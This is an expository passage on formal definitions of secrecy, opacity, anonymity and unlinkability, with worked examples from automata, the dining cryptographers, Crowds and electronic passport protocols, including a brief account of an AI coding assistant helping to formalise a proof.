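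The policy does not guarantee deniability by itself. If $r_1$ were always 1, the program would publish every answer and still satisfy the condition, so, as Naumann notes, the policy's adequacy depends on the statistics of the random bits. Even with two fair bits, if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, publishing a 1 raises the probability of yes from 1/2 to 3/4.

Naumann and Andrey Chudnov first published this framework in 2018. Its main theorem is that a program is secure if it passes an easier check, called *safety*, which compares runs step by step. When they presented the paper, they announced that the published proof was flawed. The problem was the definition of $R$, which depended only on the trace of observed events, although the permissions are instructions at particular places in the program. In the corrected version, $R$ depends on the run itself, including its internal steps.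 An alternative input belongs to $R$ if its run can be lined up with the actual one so that both reach the same permissions in the same order and agree on everything those permissions release.

The proof assistant Rocq has checked the corrected theorem. Naumann developed the formal proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, over about three weeks at an average of an hour a day. Claude Code completed routine proofs on its own and found a counterexample to the seemingly obvious claim that a further observation can never enlarge the set of inputs the observer considers possible.

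The claim failed because inputs in this framework arrive over time, and the 2018 definition included only input sequences that produced exactly the events seen so far. A longer sequence that also produced the next output was therefore excluded before that output and included after it. Naumann fixed the definition by including every sequence whose visible events begin with those already seen. The assistant had instead proposed restricting the claim to programs that pass the safety check, a suggestion Naumann calls "ridiculous".

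Safety remains stricter than security. Suppose a program prints 3 from one line if a secret number is positive and from another line otherwise. The observer learns nothing, so the program is secure. It still fails the safety check, because the two runs reach different output instructions and the check cannot match them.

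## When can someone watching events be sure that a secret condition holds?

A secret can also be a condition on what has happened, such as "the robot has entered the laboratory". The condition is *opaque* if someone who watches the system's events can never be sure that it holds. Kuize Zhang, in his slides, credits the idea to Laurent Mazaré in 2004. *Opacity Generalised to Transition Systems* (Bryans, Koutny and colleagues, 2008) extended it to transition systems, which are models that move from one state to another as events occur.

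Let $R$ be the set of a system's runs, which here are finite histories up to the present. An observation function $O$ gives what the observer sees of each run. For example, it might delete every event that no camera records. Let $\varphi$ be the set of runs in which the secret condition is true. The condition is opaque if

$$\forall \rho \in \varphi \;\; \exists \rho' \in R \setminus \varphi: \quad O(\rho') = O(\rho).$$

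Every run that satisfies the secret condition must look to the observer like some run that does not.

The function $O$ can take many forms, several of which Yin (2026) surveys in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*. Under some, whether the observer sees an event depends on what happened before it, as when a system switches off a sensor to save power. Under "Orwellian" functions, later events can change what the observer sees of earlier ones, as when someone declassifies an old file.

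### What the observer may still learn

Opacity protects a condition only when the condition is true. *Understanding and Enforcing Opacity* (Schoepe and Sabelfeld, 2015) gives the example of a program that shares its user's location but must hide visits to a clinic. The clinic is a rectangle with corners at (200, 50) and (400, 150). The program reports the fixed point (100, 200) if the user is inside the clinic and the true location otherwise.

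An observer who sees (100, 200) cannot be sure that the user is in the clinic, because the user might actually be at (100, 200). The condition "the user is in the clinic" is therefore opaque. An observer who sees (5, 5) knows that the user is not in the clinic, which opacity allows. The program violates noninterference because its output depends on the user's location.

*Symmetric* opacity requires both the condition and its negation to be opaque. Schoepe and Sabelfeld suggest achieving this by having the program report a random point outside the clinic whenever the user is inside. Their printed code does not quite achieve it, because it redraws each coordinate separately until that coordinate is outside the clinic's range. It therefore never generates a point like (300, 300), which is outside the clinic but has a first coordinate between 200 and 400. An observer who sees that point knows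 that it is the user's real location and that the user is not in the clinic. Drawing both coordinates together and rejecting only points inside the clinic would fix this.

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, suggests that one-sided opacity is enough to hide that someone opened a confidential file while still allowing normal monitoring. It suggests that health status or membership of a protected group usually needs the symmetric version, because "no" can be as sensitive as "yes".

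Nondeducibility is stronger than one-sided opacity because it requires every observation to be compatible with every value of the secret. Equivalently, "the secret is not $v$" must be opaque for every possible value $v$, so that the observer can never rule out $v$. Schoepe and Sabelfeld similarly prove that a program satisfies noninterference exactly when every condition that really concerns the secret inputs is opaque.

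### Opacity as a limit on knowledge

Opacity is also equivalent to a formula about what the observer knows. Let $s$ be an event that the observer $i$ cannot see. Write $\Diamond^{-}s$ for "$s$ has happened, now or earlier" and $\Box$ for "now and at every later time". Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, show that the occurrence of $s$ is opaque exactly when every run satisfies, from its start,

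$$\Box\,\neg K_i \Diamond^{-} s.$$

If $s$ has happened, the formula is true exactly when the observer considers possible a run in which $s$ has not happened. If $s$ has not happened, nobody can know that it has, so the formula is automatically true.

For two-sided protection, Bollig and colleagues also forbid the observer to know that $s$ has not happened:

$$\Box\,\neg\big(K_i \Diamond^{-} s \,\vee\, K_i \neg\Diamond^{-} s\big).$$

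This suits a secret bit that the system fixes at the start. It is too strict for an event that can only happen later, because the observer knows at first that the event has not happened.

Engineers want observers to detect faults, which is the opposite of keeping them secret. A system is *diagnosable* if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer knows within a fixed time that it has occurred. A system cannot be both opaque and diagnosable to the same observer for an event that can occur.

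### Working out where the system could be

Anooshiravan Saboori and Christoforos Hadjicostis adapted opacity to automata in 2007 by marking some states as secret. *Current-state opacity* requires that the observer can never be sure the system is in a secret state now. To check it, we calculate the observer's *state estimate*, the set of states the system could be in after a given series of observations. The estimate contains the current state at each point of the observer's information set.

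Suppose a system starts in state 0 and has four transitions. States 3 and 4 are secret.

| From | To | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| 0 | 2 | $a$ |
| 1 | 3 | $a$ |
| 2 | 4 | $b$ |

Before the observer sees anything, the system could still be in 0 or have moved to 1, so the estimate is $\{0,1\}$. An $a$ takes the system from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 3, which gives $\{2,3\}$. The observer cannot be sure that the state is secret, because 2 is not. If a $b$ follows, the system must have been in 2, since 3 has no transition with $b$. The estimate is now $\{4\}$, and 4 is secret, so the observer is sure that the state is secret.

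We can fix this by adding a transition from 3 to 0 on $b$. After $ab$, the system could then be in 4, in 0, or in 1 through the unseen transition.

| Observed so far | Estimate, original system | Estimate, repaired system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\{0,1\}$ | $\{0,1\}$ |
| $a$ | $\{2,3\}$ | $\{2,3\}$ |
| $ab$ | $\{4\}$ | $\{0,1,4\}$ |
| $aba$ | Cannot occur | $\{2,3\}$ |

From here the repaired system's estimates repeat. Each includes a non-secret state, so the system is current-state opaque.

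This assumes that the observer does not notice the unseen transition. In the logic of Bollig and colleagues, the observer has a clock that counts every step, including those in which nothing is visible. This observer could tell whether the first $a$ came at step 1, which leads to state 2, or at step 2, which leads to state 3, so even the repaired system would reveal its secret.

### Secrets about the past

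Under current-state opacity, the observer can still find out later that the system was in a secret state. *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) explains that researchers introduced K-step opacity for this reason. The repaired system satisfies some of the main versions and violates others.

| Version | The observer must never be sure that the system | Repaired system |
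|---|---|---|
| Current-state | is in a secret state now | Satisfied |
| Initial-state | started in a secret state | Satisfied, since 0 is not secret |
| K-step | was in a secret state at a particular moment, up to K observations ago | Satisfied for K = 1, violated for K = 2 |
| Infinite-step | was in a secret state at any particular moment | Violated |
| Language-based | has followed one of a set of secret histories | Violated if these are the histories that include a secret state |

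The violation at K = 2 occurs when the observer sees $aba$. State 4 has no outgoing transitions, so the system cannot have been there after $ab$ and must have taken the other route, through state 3. The observer now knows that the system was in a secret state just after the first $a$, although it could not tell at the time.

Yin describes a general way to calculate such delayed estimates by combining a forward and a backward search. Searching forward from the start, we find that the system could be in state 2 or 3 after the first $a$. Searching backward from the end, we find that only state 3 could then produce $ba$. State 3 is the only state in both sets, so the system must have been in state 3 after the first $a$.

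Adding a transition from 4 to 2 on $a$ restores infinite-step opacity, because either route could now have produced $aba$. But the language-based version still fails. After $ab$, the system has either just entered 4 or already passed through 3, so the observer is sure that it has visited a secret state, even though "it has visited 3" and "it has visited 4" are each opaque at that moment.

We can often turn one version into another by adding labels to the states. For example, we can check initial-state opacity as current-state opacity if we label each state with the run's starting state and treat the label as secret when that starting state is secret. *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a label to check whether the observer can know about a past visit to a secret state. The label starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 at the first secret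 state. In the repaired system, every state in the estimate after $ab$ has the label 1, so the observer knows that the visit happened. The same method works for any set of secret histories that a finite automaton can recognise, because we can run that automaton alongside the system and record its state in the label.

Infinite-step opacity can be checked by looking back a finite number of observations. According to Balun and Masopust, an automaton with $n$ states satisfies it exactly when it satisfies K-step opacity for $K = 2^n - 2$. For the five-state automaton in the example, looking back 30 observations is enough.

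### How hard it is to check

As with nondeducibility on inputs, an algorithm can search for a leak while storing only the current estimate, so checking opacity takes only polynomial memory.

*Runtime Verification* also proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete, by relating it to the problem of deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton $N$ accepts every word, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete. For any $N$, one can build a system whose first step is invisible. If the secret event happens at that step, the system can then produce any word; otherwise, it can produce only the words that $N$ accepts. The secret event is therefore opaque exactly when $N$ accepts every word.

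Diagnosability is easier to check than opacity, although both concern what the observer knows. A system is not diagnosable if two runs, one with a fault and one without, look the same for long enough. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time by following both runs together. A system is not opaque if there is a secret run for which every run that looks the same is also secret. To check this, an algorithm has to keep track of the observer's whole estimate rather than just pairs of runs.

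Standard checking tools examine runs one at a time, so they must be adapted to detect violations of opacity. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) expresses current-state opacity in HyperLTL, a logic that compares runs. HyperLTL deals with infinite runs, but the observer looks after a finite number of steps. The paper therefore lets the model stop at any time, and the stop marks the moment when two runs must look the same and only one may be in a secret state.

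More general questions take more computation to answer. Bollig and colleagues study formulas that can refer to the past and the future, set time limits such as "for the next 1,000 steps", and describe what agents know about events but not what they know about each other's knowledge. Checking an arbitrary formula of this kind is EXPSPACE-complete, even with a single agent and a single use of $K$. According to Yin, checking opacity can also be EXPSPACE-hard in a system of several connected automata.

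Opacity is undecidable for timed automata, which have clocks that measure continuous time, and for Petri nets, which can have infinitely many states, so no algorithm can check it in every case. Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions that make these problems manageable, such as assuming that the observer learns only how long a run takes. *Execution-Time Opacity Logic* (2026) introduces a logic for opacity requirements under this assumption and shows that checking them up to a fixed time limit takes polynomial memory. *Opacity problems in multi-energy timed automata* (2025) adds energy that a system can gain or use up. For a class of these systems with discrete behaviour, it gives an algorithm that needs doubly exponential memory.

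### Making a system opaque

If a system fails the check, its designer can restrict what it does or change what the observer sees.

Engineers restrict a system's behaviour by adding a *supervisor*, which watches the system and disables certain events. In the original example, a supervisor that always disables $b$ would make the system opaque, because the estimate could never shrink to $\{4\}$. But a supervisor can also cause a leak. Suppose the moves from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3 are different events that look the same to the observer, and the supervisor disables the move to 2. An observer who sees an $a$ and knows that this move is disabled can be sure that the system is in 3, while one who does not know about the supervisor still thinks that 2 is possible.

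Yin explains that it is much easier to design a supervisor if the observer will not know how it works, because the designer can then calculate the observer's estimates from the original system. If the observer does know, the estimates depend on the supervisor, which the designer has not finished. The problem is harder still if the supervisor and the observer each see events that the other misses, and for nearly two decades nobody has determined whether an algorithm can always decide if a suitable supervisor exists. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) considers an observer who knows the original system but not the supervisor in advance. Relying on the observer's ignorance is risky, since someone could reveal the supervisor's rules or work them out from enough observations.

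With continuous time, the design problem can also be undecidable. *Buffered control for opacity in timed automata* (2026) proves this for controllers that choose a sequence of permitted actions, even when observations arrive in batches. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, the undecidable problem of whether pairs of words can be arranged so that the first words, joined in order, spell the same text as the second words. A controller may have to choose an arbitrarily long sequence before the next batch shows whether the choice was right, so an algorithm for finding suitable controllers would also solve the Post correspondence problem.

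A designer can also change the observations instead of the system, by turning sensors on and off, choosing which events to announce, inserting fictitious events, or replacing real ones. In the original example, a filter that deletes every $b$ would leave the observer's estimate at $\{2,3,4\}$ after an $a$, even if the observer knows about the filter. Other filters stop working once the observer knows the rule they follow, so some researchers design filters on the assumption that the rule is public. A filter also has to leave enough information for legitimate users.

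For programs, Schoepe and Sabelfeld built one tool that monitors the code as it runs and another that treats the program as a black box and tests it on sampled inputs. They proved that both methods are sound and tried them on examples such as a program that counts how many of ten patients have a disease. A count of ten or zero reveals everyone's diagnosis, though the zero case matters only if negative results are secret too.

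Most of this work assumes that the observer only watches, but some attackers also interfere with sensors. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2026) starts from the fact that each run of an ordinary system produces exactly one observation, which need not be true when an attacker can alter the readings. It calls a set of secret behaviours strongly opaque if every one of them has a non-secret match, weakly opaque if some do, and not opaque if none does. (In work on timed automata, "weak" instead means one-sided opacity and "full" means the symmetric kind.)

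### Opacity with probabilities

An observer who is not sure of a secret may still be nearly sure. Suppose that in state 0 of the repaired system, the unseen move to 1 happens with probability 0.9 and the move to 2 with probability 0.1. The observer can never be certain that the current state is secret, but after seeing the first $a$, it gives the secret state 3 a probability of 0.9.

Researchers have therefore added probabilities to opacity in several ways. Bryans, Koutny and Mu (2013) propose four variants, each measuring a different aspect of how opaque a condition is. Yin identifies two common approaches, one of which limits the total probability of runs that make the observer certain. This probability is 0 in the repaired system and 0.1 in the original, if state 2 of the original always goes on to 4, so a designer who tolerates a 20 per cent chance of disclosure would accept both.

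The other approach limits how likely the secret can become after any observation. If the limit is one half, both systems fail at the first $a$. Limiting the probability protects better against an observer who will act on a good guess, but whether a system meets the limit is much harder to check and often undecidable. A finite automaton has finitely many sets of states, so an algorithm can examine every possible estimate, but the probabilities that an observer assigns to those states can take infinitely many values.

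In *Quantifying Opacity*, Bérard, Mullins and Sassolas (2013) also distinguish one-sided from symmetrical measures of opacity, because a one-sided measure counts only the runs that reveal that the secret condition holds and leaves out those that reveal that it doesn't.

### Secrets about what another agent knows

Sometimes the secret is that somebody knows something. Cui, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *You Don't Know What I Know*, introduced *high-order opacity* for such cases. It requires that the observer $i$ never be sure that the system's user $u$ knows $\varphi$, written $\neg K_i K_u \varphi$.

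Cui, Ma and colleagues describe a robot that moves between regions, only some of which have a radio signal. A central station sends the robot a message only when it is sure that the robot has a signal. The station sees when the robot crosses a bridge or passes a red checkpoint. An eavesdropper sees when the robot crosses a bridge or passes a blue checkpoint, and can intercept a message only if it is sure that the station is sending one.

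The shortest route to a region with a signal crosses one bridge. Both the station and the eavesdropper see the crossing, so the eavesdropper knows that the station knows where the robot is. On a longer route, the robot passes a red checkpoint, a blue checkpoint, a bridge and another red checkpoint. The station sees red, bridge, red and is sure that the robot has a signal. The eavesdropper sees blue, bridge, which it would also see if the robot had passed a blue checkpoint, then a red one, then the bridge. In that case, the station would have seen only red, bridge, and could not have told whether the robot had a signal. The longer route is therefore safe, because the eavesdropper cannot be sure that the station knows the robot has a signal.

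The robot's map as a whole is not high-order opaque, because it includes the short route. But the robot needs only one safe route. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (2026) studies the corresponding weaker condition for ordinary secrets, which requires at least one path to keep the observer unsure. It relates this condition to whether a planner can complete its task without revealing the secret.

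*Epistemic diagnosability* allows the observer to learn the secret, as long as the user always knows when this has happened and can respond, for example by changing a compromised key. In a tactical version, two cooperating agents must each act only when the other is ready, so one of them must always know whether the other knows its location.

To check such properties in general, Cui, Ma and colleagues calculate estimates of estimates. The user's estimate is a set of states, and the observer must keep track of all the estimates the user might have. A system with $n$ states has up to $2^n$ estimates and therefore up to $2^{2^n}$ sets of them. For five states, this upper limit is more than four billion. The researchers found methods that need only singly exponential time for some of these properties, including ones that matter in practice.

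## When can an observer not tell who acted, or that two actions share an author?

Sometimes the observer may know what happened but not who did it, as when a charity announces an anonymous gift. Halpern and O'Neill (2005), in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, define this kind of protection in the same framework as secrecy. Let $\theta(i,a)$ mean that agent $i$ performs action $a$ at some time in the run, past or future. The action is *minimally anonymous* with respect to the observer $j$ if, at every point,

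$$\neg K_j\,\theta(i,a).$$

This is opacity of the condition "$i$ does $a$". It is a weak requirement, since an observer who has narrowed the suspects down to two people still does not know which of them acted. *Total anonymity* requires that if $i$ performs the action, the observer must consider it possible that anyone else did:

$$\theta(i,a) \Rightarrow \bigwedge_{i' \neq j} P_j\,\theta(i',a).$$

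Many systems offer an intermediate level of anonymity. An action is *anonymous up to* a set of suspects $I_A$ if the same condition holds for every $i'$ in $I_A$. For example, the messaging system Herbivore divides its users into cliques, and a sender is anonymous up to the members of their clique. An action is *k-anonymous* if the observer always has at least $k$ suspects, who may differ between runs.

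Total anonymity does not always imply minimal anonymity. A student with one roommate cannot leave dirty dishes anonymously, because the roommate has only one suspect. Total anonymity still holds, since it requires only that the roommate consider that suspect possible. Total anonymity also holds without minimal anonymity when the observer knows that every suspect performed the action. Halpern and O'Neill prove the implication for systems with at least three agents in which no two agents perform the action in the same run.

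The definitions cover future actions because an observer might be tipped off that Alice is going to make a gift but never find out when she makes it. The observer would never know that Alice has already given, yet her gift would hardly be anonymous.

Total secrecy does not guarantee total anonymity either. If the observer learns that Carol was abroad and could not have made the gift, the observer can rule her out without learning anything about Alice's local state.

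### The dining cryptographers

David Chaum's dining cryptographers problem, published in 1988, is the standard example. Three cryptographers learn after dinner that someone has paid the bill. The payer was either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to find out whether the NSA paid, without revealing which cryptographer paid if one of them did.

Each pair of cryptographers tosses a coin that only those two can see and records it as 0 or 1. Each cryptographer then announces the exclusive or of their two coins, except that a payer announces the opposite. Every coin affects two announcements, so the coins cancel out when we take the exclusive or of all three announcements. The result is 1 if one of the cryptographers paid and 0 if the NSA did.

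Suppose Alice paid. Her coin with Bob shows 1, Bob's coin with Carol shows 0, and Carol's coin with Alice shows 1.

| | Coins seen | Exclusive or | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, who paid | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carol | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since $1 \oplus 1 \oplus 1 = 1$, everyone learns that one of the three paid. An onlooker who hears the announcements but sees no coins is left with six possibilities. Bob and Carol are each left with only two, because each sees two of the coins and knows that he or she did not pay.

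| Payer | Coins (Alice–Bob, Bob–Carol, Carol–Alice) | Onlooker | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1, 0, 1 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Alice | 0, 1, 0 | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Bob | 0, 0, 1 | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Bob | 1, 1, 0 | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Carol | 1, 0, 0 | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Carol | 0, 1, 1 | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |

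Bob's two possibilities differ in the coin he cannot see. If it shows 1, Alice paid, and if it shows 0, Carol did. Alice's payment is therefore anonymous up to all three cryptographers with respect to the onlooker, and up to Alice and Carol with respect to Bob. It is not anonymous with respect to Bob and Carol as a group, since together they know that neither of them paid.

The protocol also works for more than three cryptographers, but checking it for three does not prove anonymity for larger groups. *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) gives an automatic method that proves anonymity for every group of three or more at once. The method searches for a relation between states that behave alike, with the same probabilities, as observed by a participant who sees two coins and all the announcements.

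### Interchangeable events

Schneider and Sidiropoulos had defined anonymity in 1996 without mentioning knowledge. They used CSP, Hoare's notation for communicating programs, in which a process $P$ corresponds to a set of traces. Let $A$ be a set of events such as "Alice gives" and "Bob gives", and let $f_A$ replace every event from $A$ in a trace with the same placeholder. The process is *strongly anonymous* on $A$ if

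$$f_A^{-1}(f_A(P)) = P.$$

In other words, if we take any trace and change who gave, the result must also be a trace of the process.

In one of their examples, retold here with names, Alice always gives \$5 and Bob always gives \$10. The process has the trace "Alice gives, \$5, thanks" but not "Bob gives, \$5, thanks", so it is not strongly anonymous. Anyone who sees the amount can tell who gave it. If we hide the amounts, the process becomes strongly anonymous.

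Halpern and O'Neill prove that the CSP definition agrees with theirs if at most one agent performs the action in a run, and does so only once. A process is then strongly anonymous exactly when the action is anonymous up to the set of agents who could have performed it, for an observer who sees everything except who performed it. The CSP definition is easier to check with existing tools, but the knowledge-based one is easier to adapt to observers who see less, because the analyst changes only the observer's local state.

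### Degrees of suspicion

Like other possibilistic conditions, total anonymity allows the observer to be almost certain who acted. Halpern and O'Neill therefore define *$\alpha$-anonymity*, which limits the observer's probability for the person who acted:

$$\theta(i,a) \Rightarrow \Pr\nolimits_j[\theta(i,a)] < \alpha.$$

A low probability limit is not always enough. If the observer gives Bob a probability of 0.1 and each of 1,000 others 0.0009, Bob's action is 0.11-anonymous, but the observer still considers him about 111 times as likely to have acted as any other suspect. *Strong probabilistic anonymity* rules this out by requiring the observer to give everyone in the set of suspects the same probability.

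Requiring the observer to consider everyone equally likely to have acted is often too strict, because the observer may already have reason to suspect some people more. If someone gives \$5 million to a university, people will suspect rich alumni more than others, and no system for handling the gift can change that. We also can't require the observer's probabilities to stay fixed, as probabilistic secrecy would, because news of the gift makes every possible donor more suspect.

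*Conditional anonymity* allows the observer to learn that somebody acted, but nothing further about who it was. Let $\theta(\bar{\jmath},a)$ mean that someone other than $j$ performs $a$, and let $\mu$ be the prior probability. The condition is

$$K_j\,\theta(\bar{\jmath},a) \Rightarrow \Pr\nolimits_j[\theta(i,a)] = \mu\big(\theta(i,a) \mid \theta(\bar{\jmath},a)\big).$$

Suppose Alice is known to be generous, so that if one of the cryptographers paid, it was Alice with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Three announcements of 1 have probability 1/4 whoever paid, because in each case two of the eight equally likely coin outcomes produce them. The onlooker's probabilities therefore stay at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Bob, who knows he did not pay, gives Alice a probability of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and the announcements do not change this.

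The coins have to be fair, like the key that hides an encrypted bit. Suppose everyone is equally likely to have paid, but the coin between Carol and Alice shows 1 nine times out of ten. In the example, Bob then assigns a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 to Alice having paid, so conditional anonymity fails.

Conditional anonymity limits only what the system adds to the observer's suspicions. If Alice is certain to pay every time, her payment is conditionally anonymous even though everyone knows she paid.

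### Probable innocence in Crowds

Reiter and Rubin's Crowds system (1998) hides which of its $n$ members is requesting a web page. The requesting member, called the originator, passes the request to a member picked at random, possibly itself. Each member who receives the request passes it to another random pick with probability $p$, and otherwise sends it to the web server. The server learns nothing about who the originator is, because each member is equally likely to contact it, whoever the originator is.

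Members can learn more by colluding. Suppose $c$ members collude and one of them receives a request. The colluders want to know whether the member who passed it on originated it.

The probability that this colluder was the very first recipient is $1 - p(n-c)/n$, and in that case the sender is certainly the originator. Otherwise, the sender is a random honest member, who is the originator with probability $1/(n-c)$. The total probability is

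$$1 - \frac{p(n-c)}{n} + \frac{p(n-c)}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-c} = 1 - \frac{p(n-c-1)}{n}.$$

Reiter and Rubin say that the originator has *probable innocence* if this probability is at most one half. Rearranging gives their condition on the size of the crowd, for $p > 1/2$:

$$n \ge \frac{p(c+1)}{p - 1/2}.$$

With $p = 3/4$ and two colluders, the crowd needs at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 3 / \tfrac{1}{4} = 9$ members.

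| Members | Probability that the sender is the originator |
|---|---|
| 8 | 53% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 27% |

The probability never falls below $1-p$, which is 25 per cent here, however large the crowd. If $p$ is one half or less, no crowd is large enough to bring the probability down to one half. Halpern and O'Neill identify probable innocence with 0.5-anonymity, but their definition of 0.5-anonymity requires a probability strictly below one half, which takes ten members here.

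Probable innocence is weaker than total anonymity in one respect, because it does not require everyone to remain a suspect. It would hold even if the observer had ruled out everyone except two equally likely people. But total anonymity does not imply probable innocence, because it puts no limit on how likely the main suspect is. In a crowd of nine with two colluders, the other six honest members all remain suspects, but each has only a 1/12 probability of being the originator. The member who passed on the request is six times as likely.

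This matters more if the colluders can tell that several requests come from the same person. Suppose they receive three such requests, each over a newly drawn path, and Alice passes on all three. If all seven honest members were equally likely originators beforehand, the odds are $6^3 = 216$ to 1 in favour of Alice over any one of the others. The probability that she originated the requests is then 97 per cent, although each request by itself left her with probable innocence.

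### When two actions share an author

Two actions are *linked* if the observer knows that the same agent performed both. Halpern and O'Neill suggest a definition of *minimal unlinkability* which says that this never happens. For an observer $o$ and actions $a$ and $a'$, we can write it as

$$\neg K_o \bigvee_i \big(\theta(i,a) \wedge \theta(i,a')\big).$$

Anonymity does not guarantee unlinkability. *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune, 2017) describes an electronic tag that proves its identity by encrypting whatever number a reader sends it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each carry such a tag with its own key. An attacker with a fake reader sends the number 5 to a passing tag on Monday and again on Tuesday, and gets the same reply both times. The attacker can then tell that the same tag replied on both days without knowing which of the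 three carries it.

The attacker has none of the keys, so the tag could be anyone's, and each session is anonymous up to all three people. But the only remaining possibilities are that Alice, Bob or Carol came twice, so the attacker knows that the same person came on both days. If the attacker finds out whose tag gives that reply, they can identify the person behind every recorded visit.

This system would fail strong anonymity in CSP if we applied the definition to repeated visits. The definition requires that if "Alice, Alice" can occur with two equal replies, then "Alice, Bob" can occur with the same replies, but in this system it cannot.

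Minimal unlinkability does not guarantee anonymity either. An observer who knows that Alice came on Monday and Bob on Tuesday has not linked the two visits, but has identified both visitors. Stricter definitions also prevent the observer from learning that two sessions belong to different people. *PriSrv* (2026) states that its definition of unlinkability implies anonymity for anonymous credentials. This makes sense under a strict definition, because an observer who could name the user in each session could compare the names to tell whether the sessions belong to the same person.

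Researchers who use automated tools usually define unlinkability by comparing two systems. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a catalogue of security definitions for the protocol checkers ProVerif and Tamarin, gives the condition

$$P(s) \mid P(s) \;\approx\; P(s) \mid P(t).$$

Here an attacker must be unable to distinguish two sessions with the same identity $s$ from two sessions with different identities $s$ and $t$. The catalogue defines anonymity separately, as the attacker not knowing a participant's identifier. This definition works when identifiers are secret serial numbers, but under it the dining cryptographers would not be anonymous, because everyone at the table knows their names.

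Cryptographers tend to use a guessing game. In *BioBind* (2026), which describes a way to log in to blockchain applications without revealing who one is, the observer reads the whole public record and picks an application that neither of two users has used before. One of the two, chosen at random, logs in there once, and the observer guesses which. If $b$ is the actual user and $b'$ the guess, the observer's advantage is

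$$\left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The observer may watch either user log in to other applications, but not to the chosen one. The game therefore does not cover two logins to the same application. It also leaves out identification through the network and any metadata that differs between the two users. The guarantee from such a game depends on what the observer can see. *STAR* (2026), which limits how often anonymous users can access a service, uses a similar game but also lets the observer see which parts of memory the protected hardware reads and writes.

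### Electronic passports

Electronic passports contain a chip that readers contact by radio. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the standard, requires unlinkability, so that outsiders cannot use the chip to track the holder. Whether the standard achieves this has been disputed for more than a decade. *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity* (Horne and Mauw, 2020) recounts the dispute and adds new attacks.

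Under the original protocol, Basic Access Control, an official opens the passport and a reader scans the printed page. The reader calculates the same two keys from the page every time. The radio exchange then has three steps.

1. The passport sends a random number.
2. The reader sends back an encrypted message that contains this number, with a code that proves the message came from someone with the keys.
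3. The passport checks the code and then the number. If both are right, it sends an encrypted reply, and otherwise an error message.

Chothia and Smirnov showed in 2010 that French passports gave different error messages for a wrong code and a wrong number. An attacker could record the reader's message from one session with Alice's passport and later send it to any passport nearby.

| Passport nearby | Code | Number | Error message from a French passport |
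|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Right | Wrong, because it is from an old session | "Wrong number" |
| Someone else's | Wrong | Not checked | "Wrong code" |

The quotation marks stand for whatever signal the passport gave. The attacker learns whether Alice is present without decrypting anything, and can repeat the test for as long as she has the passport. British passports gave the same error message in both cases, which prevented this attack.

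### The dispute over indistinguishability

In 2010, another group reported a proof that passports with a single error message are unlinkable. They compared the real system with an ideal one in which each passport works only once, so that there are never two sessions to link. Let $P_k$ be a passport session with keys $k$ and $R_k$ a reader session with the same keys. In simplified form, the requirement is

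$$!\,\nu k.\,(!\,P_k \mid !\,R_k) \;\approx\; !\,\nu k.\,(P_k \mid R_k),$$

where $\nu k$ creates new keys, the vertical bar runs sessions side by side, and the exclamation mark allows any number of copies. According to Horne and Mauw, the proof went through only because of a bug in ProVerif. After the bug was fixed, the answer depended on what the symbol $\approx$ means.

Hirschi and colleagues use *trace equivalence*. Two systems are trace equivalent if every sequence of observable events in either one has a matching sequence in the other, and the attacker cannot tell the messages in the two sequences apart. They check two simpler conditions that together imply unlinkability, rather than comparing the systems directly. The first is that relations between messages must not reveal who is taking part, which rules out the tag that repeats its reply. The second is that if an attacker has interfered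 with a session, the participants' next check must fail, because otherwise its outcome could reveal whose keys they have. Using their tool, which is built on ProVerif, they established that Basic Access Control is unlinkable.

In 2019, Filimonov, Horne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Breaking Unlinkability of the ICAO 9303 Standard for e-Passports using Bisimilarity*. Bisimilarity is a stricter kind of equivalence, which we can think of as a game. One system makes a move, the other has to match it, and the states they reach must still be equivalent, no matter which system moves next or how.

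In Horne and Mauw's version of the attack, the real system starts two readers and a passport, all with the same keys. The ideal system has to match this, but each of its passports can share keys with at most one reader. The attacker then picks a reader and relays messages between it and the passport.

| | Relay through reader 1 | Relay through reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | Success | Success |
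| Ideal system, passport matches reader 1 | Success | Error |
| Ideal system, passport matches reader 2 | Error | Success |

Trace equivalence compares one complete sequence at a time, so the ideal system can match every sequence by pairing the passport with whichever reader the sequence uses. In the bisimilarity game, the ideal system must settle which reader has the right keys before the attacker chooses a reader, and the attacker then picks the other one. Such attacks are also harder to describe because the attacker's choice depends on the system's. *DeepSec* (2022) explains that one trace is enough to show that two systems are not trace equivalent, but showing that they are not bisimilar takes a winning strategy for the game.

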